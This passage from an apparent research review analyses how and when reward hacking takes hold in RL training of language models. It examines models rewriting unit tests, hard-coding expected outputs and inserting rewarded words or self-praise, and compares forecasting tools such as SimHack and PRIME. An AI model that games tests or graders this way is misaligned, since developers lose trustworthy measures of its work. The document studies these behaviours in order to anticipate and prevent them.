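The early rewrites of the tests mostly failed, while the later ones, which only printed text, worked. A failing rewrite earns a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles, the same as a failed honest attempt, while a working one earns 3.5. The average reward for rewriting the tests therefore rises as working rewrites become more common, even though the reward for each kind of rewrite stays the same.

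Three arms with fixed rewards are enough to produce a curve of this shape. In one example, 60% of rollouts are initially failing rewrites, 39.9% are honest attempts that succeed a fifth of the time, and 0.1% are working rewrites. Rewards are rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 3.5 becomes 1. Under the replicator law, the combined share of failing and working rewrites falls to 41% after five units of time, returns to 60% after 7.7 and reaches 78% after nine.

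Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what passes from honest attempts in the middle phase, which made their later rewrites more effective. In the three-arm calculation, rewrites become more effective without this learning, because the working variant grows from the start. Counting print-only rewrites during the first 25 steps would help decide between these explanations. If their log-odds rise steadily while total rewriting falls, selection among existing variants is enough to explain the improvement.

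Two further experiments support the idea that competition from honest work matters. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still returned to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts, out of 256 per step, could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase in both models.

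Their remedy changes the reward gap. It measures how strongly a rollout's internal activations point in a direction associated with shortcuts, and standardises this score within the group. When the standardised score u is above average, the remedy multiplies the rollout's reward by 1 − α/(1 + e^(−u)). With u = 1, a working rewrite's reward of 3.5 becomes 0.94 at α = 1, which is still above the 0.5 for a failed attempt. At α = 2 it becomes −1.6. This change of sign probably explains much of why Phi's final hacking rate dropped from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

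### How the optimizer changes a step

Besides dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical size, Adam averages the gradient over recent steps, which is called *momentum*. This spreads the jump from an isolated hit over time. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, about half of the jump happens within 7 steps and 90% within 22, so the exploit can keep gaining for about 20 steps after a single hit. This hardly affects the total delay if hits are hundreds of steps apart, but it can noticeably lengthen a takeover of ten steps.

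Bottman and Oblomkov measured a delay of this kind. They added up the calculated pushes in five runs and predicted that the early dip would end between steps 13 and 26. When they passed the pushes through Adam's momentum, the prediction moved to steps 22 to 30. The dip actually ended between steps 29 and 34, so momentum accounted for part of the gap.

Momentum can also speed training up. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a bandit with a KL penalty and a natural gradient, more momentum gives faster progress when gradients are exact and momentum stays within a range that prevents overshooting. This happens because gradients shrink as the policy approaches its optimum, so averaging in older, larger ones lengthens the steps. Under the softmax law, an exploit's gradient grows until the exploit's share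 reaches one half, so by the same reasoning, averaging in older, smaller gradients should slow the onset.

In their bandit, the smooth replicator law can also fail badly under sampling. A natural gradient estimated from samples divides each reward by the sampled answer's probability. One exploit with a reward of 1 in a batch of N raises its own logit by about η/(Nq), so the jump is largest when the exploit is rarest. With N = 256, q = 0.001% and η = 0.1, the jump is 39, far more than the 11.5 needed to reach a probability of one half. The replicator equation predicts a steady rise over 115 steps, but with sampling the exploit would be absent for 391 steps on average and then take over in a single step. Standard GRPO software does not divide by the probability, which is one reason its jumps are smaller.

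Experiments could test Adam's role in exploit onset by replacing it with plain gradient descent, which seems practical for this kind of training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain descent achieved strong results on mathematics and coding while changing only 0.02% to 0.46% of the parameters, sometimes nearly 500 times fewer than AdamW, a common version of Adam. The paper attributes the small number of changed parameters partly to the lack of Adam's rescaling. If a rare exploit's small gradients also move many parameters only because of that rescaling, the exploit should start later under plain descent.

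Training software often also limits the length of the whole gradient, which is called *gradient clipping*. If a batch with the first exploit has a gradient four times as long as the limit, clipping divides it by four. In plain descent, this also divides J by four. In Adam, the isolated jump would stay about the same, because Adam's division cancels the shrinking. Both statements follow from the update rules, and none of the experiments above tests them.

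### Ratio clipping and old rollouts

GRPO's clipping rule depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, this ratio is 1 when both probabilities come from the same parameters, so clipping has no effect with one update per fresh batch. The earlier estimate that a one-token exploit needs at least 35 batches to rise from 0.1% to 50% therefore applies only with several updates per batch.

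When the rule does apply, it restrains rare tokens most, as *BandPO* (2026) also notes. With the common upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability above 0.83 can't reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. *DCPO* (2025) reports that about 95% of the tokens generated by a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 training steps, so the upper limit could then affect at most the remaining 5% or so.

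Clipping limits J. If an exploit depends on one rare token and each batch can raise that token's odds by only 20%, J is at most 0.18. For N = 256 and q0 = 0.001%, the stepwise model then gives a mean takeover time of about 2,300 steps, with a coefficient of variation of 30%. With an unclipped J of 1, the mean is 620 steps and the coefficient of variation is 68%. Clipping would therefore make the onset later and more predictable. An exploit that needs three rare tokens is less restricted, because raising each token's probability by 20% raises their joint probability by 73%.

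The limit is not strict. Wang, Shan and colleagues cite an analysis by Fontana and colleagues in which momentum kept moving the parameters after clipping had removed the gradient. The limit also differs across variants of GRPO. One variant, GSPO, clips whole answers instead of tokens (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026), so an exploit's rare opening would be clipped or kept together with the rest of its answer. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GSPO, the fraction of clipped tokens was about a hundred times higher than under GRPO, yet the model learned more efficiently.

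Clipping matters more when rollouts are old, as in systems that generate answers and update the model in parallel. Suppose the exploit's share doubles every four steps and each rollout is eight steps old. The batch then contains a quarter as many exploits as the current policy would produce. If a single token determines whether an answer uses the exploit, that token's probability ratio is already 4, so clipping removes its positive gradient. The exploit's share can then grow by only about 20% every eight steps, and a rise from 1% to 50% would take around 170 steps, unless momentum carries the ratio past the limit. This calculation is untested, but it implies that the same exploit could take over abruptly in one training system and gradually in another.

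### One reward for a whole answer

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) describes how GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. An update on a rare exploit therefore also reinforces the variable names, comments and reasoning that happened to surround it. Population geneticists call the equivalent process *hitchhiking*, in which a neutral variant spreads because it shares a genome with a beneficial one. Features of the first few successful rollouts could become common in the same way, even if they contribute nothing to the exploit.

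An answer's length can also affect how fast it grows more common. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, then over answers. A token in a 100-token exploit therefore gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token program with the same advantage. A short exploit would then grow faster than it would from its reward gap alone. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch, as Bottman and Oblomkov's software did, removes this difference.

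The clipping rule also doesn't limit the push against a token that has become more likely since the software sampled it, if the token's answer has a negative advantage. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* argues that this is a greater problem for GRPO than for PPO, because a useful token can receive a large negative advantage from an answer that failed for another reason. Shared tokens, such as an exploit's opening words, could be affected in this way when the exploit often fails at a later step.

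### Graders that change during training

Developers who notice an exploit may fix the grader and continue the run. In the two-armed bandit, the fix changes Δ, and what happens next depends only on the new Δ and the current share. Bottman and Oblomkov changed the reward partway through their experiments, and their results suggest that the earlier history also matters.

In one run, the easier Datalog model trained for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3, and then the ratio was cut to 0.95. Bluffs returned to about 8% of the training answers but then declined, and the model stayed at least 89% honest. Another run used the lottery in the generous phase and the checker afterwards. Both models were almost completely honest when the reward changed, and both then trained under the same rule, but the second dipped to 29% honest before recovering to 83%. The difference was the success rate of honest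 attempts, which was 0.87 in the first model and 0.76 in the second.

These runs made the reward less favourable to honesty, whereas a repair makes it more favourable. The same mechanism still suggests that early repairs work better, because honest attempts are common enough for the model to practise. Adam could slow a late repair further. Large gradients from the takeover would keep its divisor high, and at the usual decay rate of 0.999 the divisor would take about 1,400 steps to halve. During that time, new gradients on the same parameters would have less effect.

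A repair may also leave a related exploit open. Suppose the first exploit's probability rose from 0.1% to 50%, and shared parameters raised a second exploit's log-odds by half as much. The second exploit's probability would rise from 0.001% to about 0.03%. With batches of 256, the mean wait until the model first samples it would fall from 391 steps to 12, so the next takeover could come much sooner than the starting model's q0 implies.

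### Which predictions survive

The bandit model's most robust prediction is its reward comparison. It correctly predicted the final direction of runs above the threshold in all seven of Bottman and Oblomkov's conditions, provided that the comparison uses current success rates and allows time for the early dip. It is less reliable under standard GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation may shift the threshold.

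The dependence on sampling also remains, but it applies to the whole training set. Reward can't reinforce an exploit directly until some rollout contains it. With shared parameters, that rollout may come from any prompt, and updates on honest answers can change the exploit's probability before then. An estimate of q0 from one group of prompts can therefore be misleading for the whole run. *SimHack* addresses this by learning from real runs how training on one prompt affects others.

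The exact exponents are much less reliable. Variation between prompts, Adam's rescaling and clipping all change how the delay depends on the starting share, and a good fit to past runs may not show which growth law is right. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their model of the race with two versions of the update, one linear in the momentum and one with Adam's division. Both fitted the same training curves almost equally well, but their predictions differed for new runs at a ratio of 0.93. The linear version predicted a 59% chance that honesty would survive 100 steps, and the Adam version predicted 15%. Honesty survived in one of the two runs, which isn't enough to show which version is right.

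Absolute step counts carry over even less well, because they depend on details such as the learning-rate schedule. Wu and Tang raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which is also when their models' first attempts at rewriting failed. If the increase was linear, those ten steps amounted to about five at the full rate.

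## How well fitted models predict onset in real runs

The growth laws don't give the effective speed at which an exploit spreads in a particular training setup. SimHack, a simulator built by Deng and colleagues, estimates that speed from real runs. They fit it to low-compute runs of a small model and use it to predict when exploits will appear in half of the rollouts in runs of a larger one.

### The simulator

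For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities of three behaviours: a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. It estimates the starting values by sampling the untrained model. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts the training recipe would use next and draws G rollouts for each from these probabilities, so whether a rare exploit appears depends on chance.

It then computes each rollout's GRPO advantage and updates the probabilities on a log scale. For a given prompt, let z be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of hacking and that of "anything else", and let d be the distance that training has moved z from its starting value. Leaving out momentum, one step changes d by

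η(ad + b).

The term b is a direct push, and the term ad strengthens or weakens the change that training has already made. Both a and b depend on the rollouts just sampled. Correct answers have their own equation of the same form.

The sampled rollouts can come from any prompt, so a and b must describe how each prompt affects every other. With 992 problems, that would take almost a million coefficients for each pair of behaviours. SimHack instead gives every prompt and behaviour a short "sender" vector and a short "receiver" vector. A rollout's effect on another prompt is its advantage times the inner product of its sender vector and the other prompt's receiver vector. These fitted inner products substitute for the inner products of gradients that couple prompts in a real model.

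The full dataset has 325 runs and 33 recipes. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all using the same recipe and the overwritable LeetCode tests. They then predicted results for Qwen3-4B under eight recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. They kept the fitted vectors for the larger model and changed only its starting probabilities and the recipe. The method therefore assumes that rewarding a hack on one problem shifts the log-odds on another by the same amount in both models.

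### Accuracy on the larger model

Deng and colleagues compared the median onset in 100 simulated runs with the median in five of the ten real runs. They used the other five real runs as a competing forecast, and repeated the comparison with 100 random splits of the ten runs.

| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
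| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ordered the recipes better. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

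SimHack's error is 48% of the error from using five real runs of the same recipe to predict the other five. A simulation can beat real runs here because five runs are a small sample and the test counts their noise twice. If the late runs land in one half of a split by chance, the early ones land in the other, so the two halves are about twice as far from each other as either is from the middle of all ten. A forecast exactly at that middle would have roughly half the error of the five-run forecast. SimHack's error is close to that, so its medians are about as accurate as this test can measure.

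The forecasts of early onsets are less impressive. A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over needs to know how early onset can come, so Deng and colleagues also scored forecasts of the 20th percentile of onset times. They used a pinball loss that penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack's loss averaged 0.079, nearly the same as the 0.083 for the five real runs. SimHack did worse than the real runs on three recipes, most clearly with 32 rollouts per prompt, where its loss of 0.144 corresponds to a forecast 18% too late or 72% too early.

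The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of all eight recipes on the larger model would take nearly 2,000. Estimating the starting probabilities also takes compute. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem, or about a million in total, which equals the number generated in 20 training runs of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step. They need this sample only once per starting model, and generating answers takes less compute than training on them.

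### What the test leaves out

The zero errors for the lower learning rate are almost certainly an artefact. When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. Ten real runs are very unlikely to all cross one half at the same step, so hacking probably never became dominant in either the real or the simulated runs. If so, SimHack correctly predicted that hacking would stay below one half with this recipe, but it did not predict an onset time.

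SimHack still does much better without this recipe, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the five real runs. If the recipe ranked last in both the predicted and the observed order, leaving it out also lowers the rank correlations, to about 0.78 for SimHack and 0.50 for the real runs. But this was the only recipe in the main test with a different learning rate, so the table provides little evidence of how well SimHack predicts the effect of changing the learning rate.

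A simple growth law would have made the same prediction here. The learning rate was 3/7 of the usual one, which makes onset 2.3 times later when each sampled exploit has a small effect. If the usual recipe reaches one half at step 90, the slower one would do so at step 210, but the runs of the larger model averaged only 193 steps. Deng and colleagues compare SimHack with real runs but not with a growth law whose speed was fitted to the same ten small runs, so it is unclear how much of SimHack's accuracy comes from its thousands of fitted coefficients.

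The test is also easier than predicting onset in a new training environment, because the prompts and the loophole were the same in fitting and prediction. SimHack has no vectors for prompts it wasn't fitted on. Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator on small runs with a second loophole, which let the model write code that only fits the examples in the prompt. Developers can therefore use this method only for an exploit that they can already detect and that a smaller model also learns.

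### Variation between identical runs

The errors of the five-run forecast are a rare measure of how much onset varies by chance. Excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate, the medians of two sets of five runs with the same recipe differed by 27% on average. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, this implies a coefficient of variation of about 45%. Under the same assumption, it would be around 15% when easy prompts come first and above 70% when hack-prone prompts come last.

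This variation is more than the stepwise model predicts. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.09% with 256 rollouts per batch and reaches 50% after 90 steps on average, as in earlier runs with this model and loophole. Each sampled exploit must then add about 0.05 to the log-odds, and the predicted coefficient of variation is 16%. Only the easy-first recipe varies that little. A coefficient of 45% would require each exploit to add about 0.4, but the mean onset would then be step 13.

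A single fixed jump size therefore can't explain both the delay and its variation, but jumps of different sizes could. In SimHack, an exploit's effect depends on the prompt where it occurs, so the exploit starts to spread sooner in a run that happens to sample it on an influential prompt early in training.

Because of this variation, some researchers avoid onset times. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses runs long enough for any hacking to develop fully, and reports the percentage of runs that hacked. This avoids most of the problems with unfinished runs, but it treats a takeover at step 60 the same as one at step 180. A better score for forecasts would keep the onset times and record the onset in an unfinished run as later than its last step, as is standard in survival analysis.

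### Whether the initial exploit rate predicts onset

Deng and colleagues report that a starting model with a higher hacking rate can take longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Prime Intellect found that planted words generally took over sooner if they were more common before training. The findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same.

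Different starting models can have different success rates on the task, and therefore different reward gaps between hacking and honest work. In the LeetCode task, the gap is 1.2 for a model that solves 60% of problems and 2.7 for one that solves 10%. Under the softmax law, the first model would reach onset later even if it hacked in 0.2% of answers and the second in only 0.1%. The average hacking rate also doesn't show which prompts the exploits occur on.

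Prime Intellect's own runs support this reading. With the word "silver", changing only how the visible task was scored moved onset from step 38 to step 77. Among the planted words, a 25-fold difference in starting frequency changed onset by only a factor of four.

The system prompt also affected onset. The one-billion-parameter model began hacking after 64 steps without a system prompt and after 41 when told not to write about metals or metallic colours. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals primed the model to write "silver" despite the "do not". If so, the prompt raised the word's starting frequency, and a frequency model would predict the earlier onset. With a prompt that allowed it to optimise for any scoring pattern, the model began hacking after 51 steps, but a three-billion-parameter model with the same prompt did not hack within 100 steps.

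### Rollouts and the order of prompts

In Deng and colleagues' runs, more rollouts per prompt led to earlier onset. They attribute this to faster discovery, but with 16 rollouts per prompt, an exploit that starts near 0.09% already appears after about five steps on average. A more likely cause is that GRPO gives a lone success a larger push in a bigger group.

The order of prompts also had a large effect. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with exploits the model has already found.

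They then used SimHack to choose prompt orders. They designed several by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on these and on four simpler orders. The chosen four reached onset 96.6% later on average and produced 4.7% more correct, honest answers before onset, in relative terms. Across all eight orders, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

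This shows that prompt order can nearly double the time before a takeover. It is weaker evidence that the simulator contributed to that gain, because Deng and colleagues report no real runs for the designs that SimHack rejected, which might have delayed hacking just as much.

The fitted vectors can also indicate which prompts spread an exploit. The second loophole let a wrong program pass the visible examples by accident or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Accidental passes were more common, but hard-coding came to dominate. If each prompt were a separate bandit, equal rewards would favour the more common behaviour. Hard-coding probably spread because it works on any problem with visible examples, while an accidental pass contains no trick to reuse. For the same reason, the accidental exploits that EleutherAI observed early in fine-tuning may contribute little to a takeover.

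### How soon a bias is found and how fast it spreads

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the delay and the later rise separately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model scores answers for quality and another adds a bonus α to answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and medical questions (HealthBench), with α = 0.5.

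They define onset as the point where the average bonus exceeds a threshold and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. With α = 0.5, the bonus thresholds correspond to the feature appearing in 16% to 24% of all answers, so this onset comes earlier in the takeover than t50. The spread of the 12 results is a rough measure of abruptness.

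| Task and rewarded feature | Onset step | Spread across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 14 steps | 0.53 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 6 steps | 0.57 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 142 steps | 0.86 |
| Instructions, chosen words | 116 | 46 steps | 1.09 |
| Medical, chosen words | 91 | 4 steps | 0.91 |
| Medical, friendly tone | 68 | 11 steps | 1.02 |

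Self-praise appeared late but spread quickly, as the softmax and GRPO laws predict for a rare exploit. The format appeared earlier and spread slowly. A model in which exploits differ only in starting frequency can't produce both patterns, because it gives every exploit the same takeover width.

Wang and colleagues link the delay to the odds ratio in the last column, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. Features more strongly associated with success took over earlier. This may be because training on good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain. A feature found mostly in poor answers may also lose part of its bonus through lower quality scores, which shrinks the reward gap. Rarity could also explain some of the order, since there were six runs and no control for how common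 each feature was at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why two further combinations never led to hacking.

They attribute the slow spread of the format to its difficulty. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the bandit model, a 66% success rate would lower the average bonus by only a third. Qwen3-4B probably also had to learn the format during the takeover, which the bandit model leaves out because its rewards are fixed.

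Changing α tests whether a larger reward gap speeds up both phases. For the chosen words in medical answers, it did so at first.

| Bonus α | Steps to reach 20% of answers | Further steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 20 |

Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplied both times by between 0.6 and 0.7, close to the 0.6 expected if speed is proportional to the bonus. Doubling α to 1 made little further difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain this, since a large bonus eventually accounts for most of the variation in reward. α hardly affected the format, whose rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps at every value. Wang and colleagues conclude that the speed of the later rise doesn't depend on α, which fits the results for the format better than those for the chosen words.

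### Forecasts from what the model has learned about its tests

SimHack makes its forecast before training, while Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for warning signs during a run. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems whose tests could be cheated in three ways. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and fewer than 10% of the complete ones.

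At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass limited tests, and how it might pass without solving the task. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title and unrelated to Prime Intellect, is the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

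The three abilities appeared in order. Judging correctness crossed the chosen threshold at about step 27, predicting the test results at step 47, and explaining the exploit at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% at step 164. The combined score crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, although the size of this lead depends on the two thresholds chosen.

Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later averaged 5% when the PRIME score was low and 37% when it was high. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the score adds information beyond the current hacking rate.

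The bin below 5% is too wide to establish this. It includes checkpoints with the exploit at 4% and at 0.1%, but under the GRPO law the first needs another 9/η steps to reach one half and the second needs 63/η. Since the score and the hacking rate both rise during training, a high score may only pick out the checkpoints near 4%. A fairer test would be to predict future hacking from the current log-odds and their recent slope, then check whether adding the score reduces the error.

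A second experiment has a similar problem. Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked in 40% of answers and trained it with the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed above 0.7. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original model took 164 steps to reach that level. They consider the lasting score consistent with this rapid return. However, 3% is already a large starting share. If the exploit started at 0.1% in the original model, the GRPO law alone would predict that hacking rises about seven times as fast from 3%, close to the observed factor of 7.5.

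Other results are harder to explain by frequencies alone. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model's ability to explain the remaining one improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more often. Suppressing the internal activations associated with the three abilities lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. In the bandit model, such abilities might increase J by making each rewarded exploit easier to repeat on other problems.

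Scores aren't directly comparable between models. In a comparison of model sizes and families, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked in 48% of answers, while the Qwen model with a score of 0.78 hacked in 65%. Like SimHack and EleutherAI's estimates, the method also needs examples of the exploit.

One of the paper's other runs could provide a cleaner test. After training with random rewards, the model hacked in 4% to 7% of answers, slightly more than after training with the complete tests, but its PRIME score had dropped to about 0.15. If both models were trained on the flawed tests again, a model based only on frequencies would predict that the random-reward model returns to hacking first, while the PRIME score would predict that the model trained with the complete tests does.
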